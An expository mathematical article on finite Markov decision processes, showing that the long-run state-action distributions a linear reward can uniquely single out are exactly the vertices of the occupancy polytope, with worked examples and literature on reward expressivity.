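# Which long-run state-visitation distributions a linear reward can single out in finite Markov decision processes

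## What does it mean for a reward to single out a long-run distribution?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent making repeated decisions whose outcomes are partly random. At each time step, the agent is in some state s, picks an action a, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Operations researchers use MDPs for stock control and machine replacement, and MDPs are the basis of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

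An agent that never stops usually spends a definite fraction of its time in each state in the long run, and these fractions form a probability distribution over the states. The agent can achieve only some distributions, because the transition probabilities limit where it can go and how often. A reward ranks the achievable distributions by the average reward per step, and it singles one out if that distribution ranks above all the others. The question is which distributions can be singled out by some reward. The sets of states and actions are finite here, except where continuous spaces are later discussed for comparison.

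A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, the rule may depend on the whole history so far and may choose actions at random. A stationary policy uses only the current state and applies the same rule at every step. A deterministic stationary policy also involves no randomness, so it is a table with one action for each state. An MDP with |S| states and |A| actions in each state has |A|^|S| such tables, a finite number. Puterman and Chan (2022) note in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* that a policy that depends on history can produce a sequence of states that is not a Markov chain, even though the model is Markov.

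Under a fixed stationary policy, the states form a Markov chain. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) defines a state as transient if the expected number of visits to it is finite, and recurrent if the chain keeps returning to it forever. The recurrent states fall into recurrent classes, which the chain cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. Every finite chain has at least one recurrent class. An MDP is unichain if every deterministic policy produces exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states, and multichain if some policy produces several.

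### Long-run frequencies and average reward

The occupancy measure x(s,a) is the long-run fraction of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a:

x(s,a) = lim (1/T) Σₜ Pr(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a), as T → ∞,

where Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at time t, and the sum runs over the first T steps. Summing over actions gives the state distribution, d(s) = Σₐ x(s,a). The occupancy measure carries more information, and it is the right object for most purposes because rewards usually depend on the action as well as the state.

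The average reward is the long-run mean reward per step, and it is linear in x. One line shows it:

(1/T) E[Σₜ r(Sₜ,Aₜ)] = Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) · (1/T) Σₜ Pr(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a) → Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) x(s,a).

The equality only regroups the rewards by the state-action pair that produced them. So if one occupancy measure is a 30:70 mixture of two others, its average reward is the same mixture of theirs, whatever the reward function. The equality can fail when there are infinitely many states. In *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) give an example where the states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, the process moves up by one at every step, and each step has a cost of 1. The long-run frequency of every state is zero, but the average cost is 1, so the frequencies don't determine the average cost.

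Some applications have a reward r(s,a,s') that depends on the next state too. This adds nothing new to the problem. Puterman and Chan replace it by its expected value,

r(s,a) = Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) r(s,a,s'),

and the long-run average stays the same. The reason is that the agent has no separate control over where it lands. As Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies*, show, the long-run frequency of the triple (s,a,s') is always x(s,a)P(s'|s,a), so the occupancy measure already fixes it.

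### Stay or switch

A process with two states, 1 and 2, is enough to illustrate most of what follows. Each state has two deterministic actions, "stay", which keeps the process in that state, and "switch", which moves it to the other. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use the same process, except that they label each action by the next state.

A stationary policy switches states with probability p in state 1 and q in state 2. Moves from 1 to 2 alternate with moves from 2 to 1, so the two are equally frequent in the long run, which means d(1)p = d(2)q. Combined with d(1) + d(2) = 1, this gives d(1) = q/(p+q). The policy "settle in 1" stays in state 1 and switches in state 2 (p = 0, q = 1). "Alternate" always switches (p = q = 1), and "coin flip" switches half the time in either state (p = q = 1/2).

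| Policy | x(1,stay) | x(1,switch) | x(2,stay) | x(2,switch) | d(1) | d(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternate | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coin flip | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Alternating and flipping a coin lead to the same state distribution but different occupancy measures. A reward that depends only on the state gives them the same average reward, while a reward for switching does not. Alternation also shows why the definition takes an average over time. An agent that starts in state 1 and alternates is in state 1 with probability 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. This sequence never converges, but its running average converges to 1/2.

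The formula for d(1) fails only when p = q = 0. The agent then stays where it started, so each state is its own recurrent class and the long-run distribution depends on the starting state. Because this policy gives more than one recurrent class, the process is multichain.

### A unique distribution is not a unique policy

Suppose the reward is 1 for every "stay" and 0 for every "switch". An agent that settles in state 1 gets an average reward of 1, the maximum, so the distribution that puts all its weight on (1,stay) is optimal. Settling in state 2 also gives an average of 1, as does any mixture of the two, which the agent can obtain if it starts in a random state and never moves. Optimality is a weak property, since every achievable distribution is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere.

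A reward singles out a distribution when that distribution is the only achievable one that maximises the average reward. For example, a reward of 1 for staying in state 1 and 0 for everything else singles out the distribution with x(1,stay) = 1. The average reward is then x(1,stay), which reaches 1 only if the share of time the agent spends doing anything else tends to zero.

Even so, this reward has infinitely many optimal policies, because in state 2 the agent may switch with any positive probability. It eventually reaches state 1 and stays there, so the length of the wait does not affect the long-run average. *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (2022) criticizes the average-reward criterion for depending only on the steady-state distribution and ignoring the transients. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021)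 gives an example from Puterman's textbook, a two-state environment in which every stationary policy is optimal because all have an average reward of −1. Dewanto and Gallagher review a family of stricter criteria that also compare the rewards earned on the way. The last of these, Blackwell optimality, requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, where the discount factor is the number below 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. Questions about long-run distributions do not require breaking these ties.

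*Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2013) reviews how to recover an optimal policy from an optimal x. In a unichain MDP, the agent may take any action in the states that x never visits, but in a multichain MDP its actions there must lead to the states that x does visit. Kallenberg's example has three states in a row, with a reward of 2 for remaining in the first, 3 for remaining in the second and 4 for remaining in the third. The optimal x is unique and puts all its weight on remaining in the third state. A policy that picks arbitrary actions in the other two states can leave the agent stuck in the second forever, earning 3. In the stay-or-switch process, the corresponding mistake is to choose "stay" in state 2, because an agent that starts there never collects any reward.

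If a state has positive frequency, the occupancy measure fixes a stationary policy's action probabilities there at x(s,a)/d(s). A reward of 1 for every switch singles out the alternating distribution, which gives weight to both states, so alternating is the only optimal stationary policy. Uniqueness fails again if policies can use memory or a clock. An agent that alternates except at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it stays put, deviates 1,000 times in the first million steps, or 0.1% of the time, and that share keeps shrinking towards zero. It therefore has the same occupancy measure and average reward as an agent that always alternates. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, make the general point that policies and occupancy measures do not correspond one to one.

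### When the frequencies do not settle

The limit that defines x always exists for a stationary policy in a finite MDP, but it may not exist for a history-dependent policy. Suppose the agent alternates between states 1 and 2, starting in state 1 and staying for 1, 2, 4, 8, ... steps. It spends 5 of the first 15 steps in state 1, and 21 of the first 31. The fraction of time spent in state 1 keeps swinging between one third and about two thirds, because each stay is longer than all the earlier ones combined.

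Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, avoid this problem by admitting only policies whose frequencies converge. Luo and Pappas allow all policies and use limit points, the values that the frequencies approach along some sequence of increasing times. Limit points always exist because the frequencies up to time T are a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1. The doubling policy has a limit point for every value of d(1) from 1/3 to 2/3.

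One has to take limit points of the whole list of long-run frequencies together, because such a limit point is always a distribution. Altman and Shwartz describe a process with one state and two actions in which a policy alternates between the actions in long blocks. If one records the highest long-run average for each action separately, both actions appear to take up all of the agent's time, which is impossible.

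Kallenberg reports a theorem from Cyrus Derman's 1970 textbook on finite MDPs that every limit point, under any policy, is a mixture of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, so allowing the extra policies does not enlarge the set of distributions to consider. When the average reward also fails to converge, Kallenberg uses its lower limit, which is the smallest value of Σ r(s,a)x(s,a) over the policy's limit points x.

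Under that convention, if a reward singles out a distribution x* that the agent can attain, then the frequencies of any policy that earns the optimal average converge to x*. This is because every limit point of those frequencies must earn the optimal average, and only x* does. Without uniqueness, an optimal policy's frequencies may not converge. For example, when every "stay" pays 1, the doubling policy is optimal because its switches become vanishingly rare, but it has no long-run distribution. When only staying in state 1 pays, the doubling policy's average reward is 1/3, so it is not optimal.

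### The answer in outline

In a finite MDP whose starting state is left free, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. The measures that some reward singles out are exactly its vertices, the corner points that are not mixtures of two others. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses one direction of this result in a proof, namely that every vertex is the unique optimum under some reward. In the stay-or-switch process, the vertices are settling in 1, settling in 2 and alternating. The coin-flip distribution is a mixture of one half alternating and one quarter each of the other two, so it cannot score strictly higher than all three under any reward.

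On a continuous state space, which distributions a reward can single out depends on how smooth the reward function has to be. Smoothness doesn't matter on a finite set, where a reward is only a list of numbers. The usual continuous setting is a dynamical system, in which a fixed map moves the points of the space and there are no actions. The invariant measures, which are the probability distributions that the map preserves, take the place of the long-run distributions. In *Ergodic optimization in dynamical systems*, Jenkinson calls an invariant measure that gives a function its largest possible average a maximizing measure. The ergodic measures, which are not mixtures of other invariant measures, correspond to the vertices. Every ergodic measure is the only maximizing measure of some continuous function. Far fewer are the only maximizing measure of a Lipschitz function, one whose values at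 any two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between them.

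## What shape do the achievable distributions form, and which of them are vertices?

The occupancy polytope X consists of all lists of numbers x(s,a), one for each state-action pair, that meet three kinds of constraint:

Σₐ x(s',a) = Σₛ,ₐ x(s,a) P(s'|s,a) for every state s' (flow balance);

Σₛ,ₐ x(s,a) = 1;

x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

The left side of the balance equation is the share of time the agent spends in s', and the right side is the rate at which it arrives there. X is a polytope because finitely many linear equations and inequalities define it and every entry lies between 0 and 1.

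Long-run frequencies satisfy flow balance because an agent that occupies a state at some step must have arrived there, unless it started there. Luo and Pappas show that, over the first T steps, the two sides of the equation for s' differ by (1/T) times the difference between the probability that the agent starts in s' and the probability that it moves to s' at the end of step T. The gap is therefore at most 1/T under any policy, so every limit point of the frequencies lies in X.

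The agent can also achieve every x in X if it may start in any state, though a fixed starting state may limit it to part of X. To achieve a given x, Mannor and Tsitsiklis draw the starting state at random from d and then take action a in state s with probability x(s,a)/d(s). Flow balance keeps the state's distribution at d after every step, so the long-run frequencies equal x. They also prove that, under any policy, the probability that the frequencies recorded in a single run lie more than a given distance from X falls exponentially with the length of the run.

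In the stay-or-switch process, flow balance reduces to x(1,switch) = x(2,switch), since the agent can't leave state 1 twice without returning in between. If u = x(1,stay) and v = x(2,stay), each switch has frequency (1 − u − v)/2, so u and v determine the whole distribution. They must satisfy u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 and u + v ≤ 1, so X is a triangle. Its vertices are (u,v) = (1,0), where the agent settles in state 1, (0,1), where it settles in state 2, and (0,0), where it alternates. The coin-flip policy gives the interior point (1/4,1/4).

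### The linear programme

Since the average reward is linear in x, finding its maximum is a linear programme, the problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints:

maximise Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) x(s,a) over all x in X.

Kallenberg traces this programme to separate 1960 papers by de Ghellinck and Manne. Both treated the irreducible case, in which the agent keeps returning to every state under every deterministic policy. D'Epenoux published the counterpart for discounted rewards the same year. Denardo extended the average-reward result to unichain MDPs in 1970.

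Multichain MDPs took longer, because the best average reward can depend on where the agent starts. The programme over X finds the best average only for the most favourable starting states. Denardo and Fox proposed a larger programme in 1968, with a second set of variables that track how the agent gets from its starting state to the states where it ends up. It yielded the best average from every starting state, but extracting an optimal policy took several more steps, including a second linear programme. Derman remarked in his 1970 textbook that nobody had published a satisfactory treatment of the case with several recurrent classes. Kallenberg recalls that this remark prompted his doctoral work with Arie Hordijk. Hordijk and Kallenberg (1979), in *Linear Programming and Markov Decision Chains*, showed that a single linear programme is enough to find an average-optimal policy in any finite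 MDP.

A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a vertex, and possibly at other points too. So comparing the vertices of X is enough to find a maximum.

### One action per state, one recurrent class

Call a state visited if d(s) > 0. A member x of X is a vertex exactly when

- x gives positive weight to only one action in each visited state, and
- the visited states form a single recurrent class under those actions.

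Altman and Shwartz credit Derman with showing that, in the finite case, extreme points correspond to deterministic policies if every stationary policy has a single recurrent class. The second condition matters when that assumption fails. In the stay-or-switch process, the policy that always stays is deterministic, but if the starting state is random, its occupancy measure is a mixture of the measures for settling in state 1 and settling in state 2, so it is not an extreme point.

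We can prove that a vertex must satisfy both conditions by counting equations. Suppose that, for some x in X, a non-zero list z of changes to the positive entries keeps flow in balance and adds up to zero. Then for a small enough ε > 0, both x + εz and x − εz are in X, and x is halfway between them, so x is not a vertex. The equations must therefore determine a vertex's positive entries completely, which requires at least as many independent equations as there are positive entries.

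Let k be the number of visited states. Actions with positive weight never lead out of these states, because any flow into another state would give that state a positive frequency too. The balance equations for unvisited states therefore reduce to 0 = 0, leaving k equations. Adding these gives an identity, since both sides equal the total of all the entries, so any one of them follows from the other k − 1. Together with the requirement that the entries sum to one, this leaves at most k independent equations, so a vertex has at most k positive entries. Each of the k visited states has at least one positive entry, so each has exactly one, which is the first condition.

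With one action in each visited state, the agent's movement among these states is a Markov chain, and d is a stationary distribution of this chain, meaning that it stays the same from one step to the next. A stationary distribution gives no weight to transient states, so all k states are recurrent and split into m recurrent classes. Nothing flows between classes, so the balance equations within each class add up to an identity, and one equation per class is redundant. This leaves k − m independent balance equations, plus the requirement that the entries sum to one. These equations must determine the k positive entries, so k ≤ k − m + 1, which forces m = 1.

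For the converse, suppose x satisfies both conditions and is a mixture of y and z, two members of X. Wherever x is zero, y and z are also zero, because a mixture of non-negative numbers is zero only if both are. So y and z give weight only to actions that x gives weight to, and their state distributions are stationary for the same Markov chain. A chain with one recurrent class has only one stationary distribution, so y = z = x, and x is a vertex.

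This argument does not require the MDP to be unichain, which is convenient because that condition is hard to check. Kallenberg cites a 2007 proof by Tsitsiklis that checking it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly.

Luo and Pappas do assume a unichain MDP, and they count over the whole state space. At a vertex, at least |S|(|A| − 1) of the |S||A| entries must be zero, since only |S| of the equations are independent. This count alone doesn't rule out randomisation. With three states and two actions, it allows three positive entries, so it would allow a vertex at which the agent stays in one state and uses both actions there. Counting only the equations of the visited states rules out randomisation. Luo and Pappas instead rule it out by looking at what happens between returns to a state where the policy randomises.

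Suppose that an agent randomises between two actions in state z. Each time it comes back to z, it is in effect drawing one of two policies and following it until the next return. The long-run frequencies are a mixture of those of the two policies. If the agent draws policy 1 with probability α, the weight on policy 1 in the mixture is

ατ₁ / (ατ₁ + (1 − α)τ₂),

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the average numbers of steps between returns to z under each policy. The weight differs from α because a policy with long excursions takes up more time per draw. For example, let the agent in the stay-or-switch process flip a coin in state 1 and always switch in state 2. "Stay" brings it back to state 1 after one step and "switch" after two. The weight on settling in state 1 is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3, and the weight on alternating is 2/3.

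Altman and Shwartz use the same device to extend the theorem to countably many states. They also need to assume that the states form one recurrent class with finite average return times under every stationary policy, and that no policy lets the frequencies drift towards ever higher-numbered states.

### A test that uses only supports

The support of x is the set of state-action pairs to which x gives positive weight. The vertex theorem can be restated in terms of supports alone. A member x of X is a vertex exactly when no other member of X has its support contained in the support of x.

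One direction is immediate. If x is not a vertex, it is a mixture of two other members of X, and both of their supports lie inside its own. For the other direction, suppose that y is a different member of X whose support lies inside that of x. Move from x a little way directly away from y, to the point

w = (1 + ε)x − εy.

This point satisfies the same linear equations, and its entries are non-negative if ε is small enough, because y is positive only where x is. So w is in X. Since x lies strictly between w and y, x is not a vertex.

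The same step lets us write any x as a weighted average of vertices. If we increase ε until some entry of w reaches zero, w has a smaller support than x. For the coin-flip distribution, with y as the alternating one, both switching entries reach zero at ε = 1, and w gives weight 1/2 to staying in each state. The coin-flip distribution is halfway between w and the alternating one, and w is halfway between settling in state 1 and settling in state 2. In general, we can repeat the step until only vertices are left, each time choosing y to be a vertex whose support lies inside that of the current point. Each round removes at least one pair from the support, so the process ends.

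The supports of the vertices depend only on which transitions have positive probability, because recurrence does too. The exact probabilities affect only the weights. Suppose "switch" in state 2 works only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in state 2. The process still has three vertices with the same supports, but an agent that always tries to switch now spends 1/3 of its time in state 1 and 2/3 in state 2, rather than half in each.

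### Dimension and edges

If some policy visits every state infinitely often, the dimension of X is the number of state-action pairs minus the number of states. An agent that chooses among all its actions at random then also keeps returning to every state, so X has a member whose entries are all positive. A short move from that member stays in X if it preserves the equations, so only the independent equations reduce the dimension. All the states belong to one recurrent class, so exactly one balance equation is redundant. Including the equation that makes the entries sum to one, there are as many independent equations as states. The stay-or-switch process has four pairs and two states, so X has dimension 2, which matches the triangle.

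The formula can fail otherwise. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a process with two states, each with a single action that keeps the agent there. The formula gives 2 − 2 = 0, but X is a line segment, because each split of the starting probability between the states gives a different member. A state that the agent can never return to makes the formula's result too high. If we add a third state to the stay-or-switch process, and both of its actions lead to state 1, the formula gives 6 − 3 = 3, but X is still a triangle.

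To correct for both problems, we first discard every state-action pair that has zero frequency in all members of X, along with the states that have no pairs left. We then let m be the number of recurrent classes when the agent randomises over all the remaining actions. The dimension is the number of remaining pairs minus the number of remaining states, plus m − 1. For the two states without choices, m = 2 and the dimension is 1.

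An edge of X is the segment between two neighbouring vertices. Luo and Pappas prove that in a unichain MDP the deterministic policies at the two ends differ in exactly one state, and that randomising in that state alone achieves every point on the edge. The general dimension formula, applied to the pairs that have positive weight at either end, gives a criterion for all finite MDPs. Two vertices are neighbours if they use different actions in exactly one of the states that have positive weight at both, or if no state has positive weight at both.

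The triangle has edges of both kinds. Settling in state 1 and alternating both visit state 1 but use different actions there, so randomising between those actions achieves every point on the edge between them. Settling in state 1 and settling in state 2 share no visited state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that no stationary policy that starts in state 1 achieves the midpoint of this edge. The agent needs either a random starting state or a policy that changes over time, such as staying in each state in turn for longer and longer blocks so that switches become rare.

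Ortner's *Linear Dependence of Stationary Distributions in Ergodic Markov Decision Processes* derives some results that fit this geometry. It considers MDPs in which every policy visits all the states, and compares policies that differ only in n states, where each policy picks one of two actions. Together these policies use |S| + n state-action pairs, so their occupancy measures lie in a polytope of dimension n. Any n + 2 of these measures are therefore linearly dependent, and so are the corresponding state distributions. Ortner gives formulas that compute one such state distribution from n + 1 others, except in certain degenerate cases.

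With n = 2 there are four policies, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11 by their choices in the two states. Their occupancy measures are the corners of a quadrilateral. Neighbouring corners differ in one choice, so 00 is opposite 11 and 01 is opposite 10. The diagonals cross, and the average reward at the crossing point lies between the values at 00 and 11 and also between the values at 01 and 10. So 00 and 11 can't both earn more than each of the other two. Ortner proves this by algebra and extends it to any number of states, showing that if some combination of two policies earns less than both, another combination earns more than both.

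### Vertices as cycles

Suppose every action leads to a single next state with certainty. The MDP is then a graph with a node for each state and an arrow for each action. Flow balance requires the total weight on the arrows into a node to equal the total weight on the arrows out of it. At a vertex, only one arrow out of each visited node has positive weight, and following these arrows leads through every visited node before returning to the start. The vertices therefore correspond one-to-one to the simple cycles of the graph, the closed routes that pass through no node twice. On a cycle of k arrows, each arrow has weight 1/k. An arrow from a node to itself is a cycle of length 1, and two actions that lead from one state to the same next state belong to different cycles.

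The average reward at such a vertex is the mean of the rewards around the cycle, so an optimal agent reaches a cycle with the highest mean reward and follows it forever.

There can be far fewer cycles than policies. Take ten states, with an action in each state for moving to any of the ten, including the current one. There are 10¹⁰ deterministic policies, or ten billion. The number of simple cycles is

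Σₖ C(10,k) (k − 1)! = 1,112,083,

where k runs from 1 to 10, C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k states, and (k − 1)! is the number of ways to arrange them in a cycle. Many policies share a vertex because they differ only in states that the agent eventually leaves, and others have several recurrent classes and so don't single out a vertex. X has dimension 100 − 10 = 90. The linear programme doesn't have to list the cycles. It has only 100 variables and 11 equations, one of them redundant.

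### Kallenberg's three states

In Kallenberg's example of three states in a row, transitions are deterministic. The agent can remain in its current state or move to a neighbouring one, so states 1 and 3 have two actions each and state 2 has three. The rewards for remaining are 2, 3 and 4, as already given. The agent gets 0 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 1 for either move out of state 2, and 2 for moving from state 3 to state 2.

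Write x(1→2) for the frequency of the move from 1 to 2, and so on. The balance equations for the end states are x(1→2) = x(2→1) and x(2→3) = x(3→2). The one for state 2 is

x(2→1) + x(2→3) = x(1→2) + x(3→2),

which follows from the other two. The graph has five simple cycles.

| Vertex | Positive entries | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remain in 1 | x(1→1) = 1 | 2 |
| Remain in 2 | x(2→2) = 1 | 3 |
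| Remain in 3 | x(3→3) = 1 | 4 |
| Go back and forth between 1 and 2 | x(1→2) = x(2→1) = 1/2 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 |
| Go back and forth between 2 and 3 | x(2→3) = x(3→2) = 1/2 | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 |

The maximum is 4, matching the value Kallenberg reports. There are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 deterministic policies. Five have a single recurrent class, and each of these gives a different vertex. The other seven have two or three recurrent classes. Seven state-action pairs minus three states gives dimension 4, the largest possible for a polytope with five vertices. X is therefore a four-dimensional simplex, and each of its members is a unique mixture of the five vertices. The weight on each "remain" vertex is the frequency of that action, and the weight on each other vertex is twice the frequency of either of its moves.

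Linear programming also offers a way to confirm the maximum without listing any vertices. Kallenberg pairs the programme over X with a companion, or dual, programme. It looks for the smallest number v for which there are numbers u(s), one for each state, such that

v + u(s) − Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) u(s') ≥ r(s,a) for every s and a.

If v and u satisfy these inequalities, then v is an upper bound on the average reward. Multiplying each inequality by x(s,a) and adding them up gives v ≥ Σ r(s,a)x(s,a), because the terms in u cancel by flow balance.

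In the example, Kallenberg's solution is v = 4 with u(1) = 0, u(2) = 3 and u(3) = 5. Subtracting the right side of each inequality from the left gives the amount by which each action falls short:

average reward = 4 − [2x(1→1) + x(1→2) + 6x(2→1) + x(2→2) + x(2→3) + 4x(3→2)].

Alternating between states 1 and 2, for instance, falls short of 4 by 1/2 + 6/2 = 3.5, which gives the 0.5 in the table. Every action except staying in state 3 appears in the bracket with a positive coefficient, so the average reward is 4 if the agent spends all its time staying in state 3, and less than 4 at every other point of X.

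## Why can only a vertex be the unique optimum, and why can every vertex be one?

Suppose that a distribution x in X is not a vertex. Then it is a mixture of two other members of X, x = λy + (1 − λ)z, with λ strictly between 0 and 1. Write r·x for the average reward Σ r(s,a)x(s,a). Since the average reward is linear,

r·x = λ(r·y) + (1 − λ)(r·z).

A weighted average of two numbers can't exceed both of them, so y or z earns at least as much as x. That means x is not the only optimum, so a reward can single out only vertices.

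For the converse, let x be a vertex, and let the reward be 1 for every state-action pair in the support of x and 0 for every other pair. The average reward of any distribution y is then the share of time that y spends on the support of x. For x this share is 1, the maximum. Any other y with average reward 1 would have its support inside the support of x, which is impossible by the support test for vertices. So x is the unique optimum for this reward.

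In Kallenberg's three-state example, going back and forth between states 1 and 2 had an average reward of 0.5, the lowest of the five vertices. If the moves 1→2 and 2→1 each have reward 1 and everything else has reward 0, the same behaviour averages 1 and the other four vertices average 0. In other MDPs, another vertex may use some of the state-action pairs with reward 1, but it also uses at least one with reward 0, so its average is below 1.

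The construction assumes that the designer can set the reward of each pair freely. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* studies a designer who can only add non-negative amounts to existing rewards, at certain states and within a fixed budget. Under these limits, it may be impossible to give the agent a unique best response, even in very common cases.

### Exposed points and the stadium

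An exposed point of a convex set is a point at which some linear function has its unique maximum over the set. A reward is a list of coefficients for a linear function on X, so the distributions that a reward can single out are the exposed points of X. The mixture argument shows that exposed points of any convex set are extreme, meaning they are not mixtures of two other points. If the set has curved sides, an extreme point may not be exposed.

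Attaching half-discs of radius 1 to the left and right sides of the square with corners (±1, ±1) gives a stadium. The point (1,1), where the straight top edge meets the right-hand arc, is an extreme point. If it were a mixture of two other points of the stadium, both would have height 1, because no point of the stadium is higher. One of them would then lie to the right of (1,1) at the same height, and the stadium has no such point.

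But (1,1) is not exposed. The boundary has no kink there, so only one line touches the stadium at (1,1) without cutting through it, and that line is horizontal. A linear function with its maximum at (1,1) must therefore be a multiple of height, and height is equally large along the whole top edge. Tilting the function slightly doesn't help. If it is height plus ε times the horizontal coordinate, for a small positive ε, its unique maximum is at

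(1 + ε/√(1 + ε²), 1/√(1 + ε²)),

which lies on the arc. As ε shrinks, the maximum gets as close as we like to (1,1), but at ε = 0 the whole edge ties.

This can't happen in a polytope, because a polytope has finitely many flat sides and each vertex is the only point where certain sides meet. Each side corresponds to a linear inequality that holds with equality on that side. Adding the inequalities for the sides that meet at a vertex gives a bound on a linear function. The function reaches that bound only where all of those inequalities hold with equality, which is only at the vertex. At (1,1), the stadium has only one such inequality, height ≤ 1, and it holds with equality along the entire edge.

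For X, the inequalities are x(s,a) ≥ 0, and those that hold with equality at a vertex belong to the pairs that the vertex does not use. Adding them up amounts to giving a reward of −1 to every unused pair and 0 to every used pair. This is the earlier reward, which gives 1 to used pairs and 0 to unused ones, with 1 subtracted everywhere. So in a finite MDP every vertex is an exposed vertex.

### Almost every reward has a unique optimum

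Many rewards single out the same vertex. A reward r singles out v exactly when

r·v > r·w for every other vertex w.

These are finitely many strict inequalities, and they are linear in r. They still hold if we multiply r by a positive number, add another reward that satisfies them, or change r by a small enough amount. The rewards that make v the unique optimum therefore form an open convex cone. It is enough to check the neighbours of v, because a vertex of a polytope that gives a higher reward than all its neighbours also gives a higher reward than every other point.

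In the stay-or-switch process, let a be the reward for staying in state 1, b the reward for staying in state 2, and c the mean of the two switching rewards. The three vertices have average rewards a, b and c, so the cone for alternating consists of all rewards with c > a and c > b. Adding 5 to the reward for switching out of state 1 and subtracting 5 from the reward for switching out of state 2 leaves c unchanged, so it doesn't affect which vertex is optimal.

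If a reward r has more than one optimal distribution, at least two vertices v and w tie for the best average, so r·v = r·w. The rewards that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer than the space of all rewards and therefore zero volume. Each pair of vertices gives one hyperplane. Kallenberg's example has 10, and the ten-state process with 1,112,083 cycles has at most about 618 billion, since some may coincide, but their total volume is still zero. So if we draw the rewards at random from any distribution with a density, the optimum is unique with probability 1. If the four rewards of the stay-or-switch process are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, settling in state 1 and settling in state 2 are each optimal with probability 34.8%, and alternating is optimal with probability 30.4%. Alternating is optimal less often because the mean of two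 draws varies less than a single draw.

Rewards that people write by hand, however, tend to use a few round numbers, which often produce ties. Of the 16 rewards for the stay-or-switch process that use only 0 and 1, seven have more than one optimal distribution. A designer can break such a tie with an arbitrarily small change to the reward, but an equally small error might undo it.

A reward well inside the cone is safer. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* proposes choosing an "interior-point allocation" and proves that it withstands ties, small errors in what the designer knows about the agent's own reward, and certain departures from perfect maximisation. It also proves that without an optimal interior-point allocation, the designer can't guarantee the best outcome if the agent breaks ties unfavourably.

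### Sets of policies that no reward picks out

Much of the recent literature on what rewards can express concerns sets of policies. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer with a set of acceptable deterministic policies. They look for a reward under which all the acceptable policies tie for the best value and every other policy does worse. A policy's value is its expected sum of discounted rewards from a given starting state.

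Abel and colleagues' main example has two states with two actions each, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. No reward makes exactly these two policies optimal. They argue that whether an action is optimal in one state can't depend on which optimal action the agent takes in the other. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the policies that choose the same action in both states are optimal too.

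We can see the reason in the stay-or-switch process. Let the agent start in either state with probability 1/2, with a discount factor of 0.9. Weight each step by its discount and rescale the weights to add up to 1. The discounted occupancies of the four deterministic policies are then the corners of a quadrilateral:

| Policy | Weight on (1,stay) | Weight on (2,stay) |
|---|---|---|
| Settle in 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
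| Settle in 2 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Always stay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alternate | 0 | 0 |

Settling in state 1 gives only 0.95 because an agent that starts in state 2 has to use its first step to switch. The point halfway between the two settling policies is (0.475, 0.475), which is also a mixture of 95% always staying and 5% alternating. If both settling policies are optimal, so is this halfway point, and therefore always staying and alternating must be optimal too. Ortner's quadrilateral gives the same conclusion for average rewards in MDPs where every policy visits all the states.

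Abel and colleagues also prove that a linear programme can decide in polynomial time whether any reward expresses a given set of policies, and find one if it exists. Its unknowns are the rewards, and it maximises the gap between the acceptable policies and those that differ from an acceptable policy in one state. In an experiment, they drew random sets of policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, with 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting some sets were inexpressible, and the expressible fraction fell as the policies in a set differed more from each other. This fits the geometry, because mixtures of very different policies cover more of the polytope.

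Using several rewards can avoid this problem. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a policy acceptable if it reaches a threshold on each reward. In the example of Abel and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.9, one reward gives 1 for each use of the second action and the other gives −1. The thresholds require the discounted count of these uses to be between 2 and 8, out of a possible 10. The two policies that use both actions pass, and the two that repeat one action fail, with counts of 0 and 10. Miura proves that such rewards exist for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same discounted occupancy as an unacceptable one.

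That condition excludes a different kind of counterexample from Abel and colleagues, in which the designer accepts only one of two policies that differ in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that these policies produce identical experience, so a preference between them is not a preference about outcomes. The two policies also have the same state-visitation distribution, so the example does not prevent a reward from singling out that distribution.

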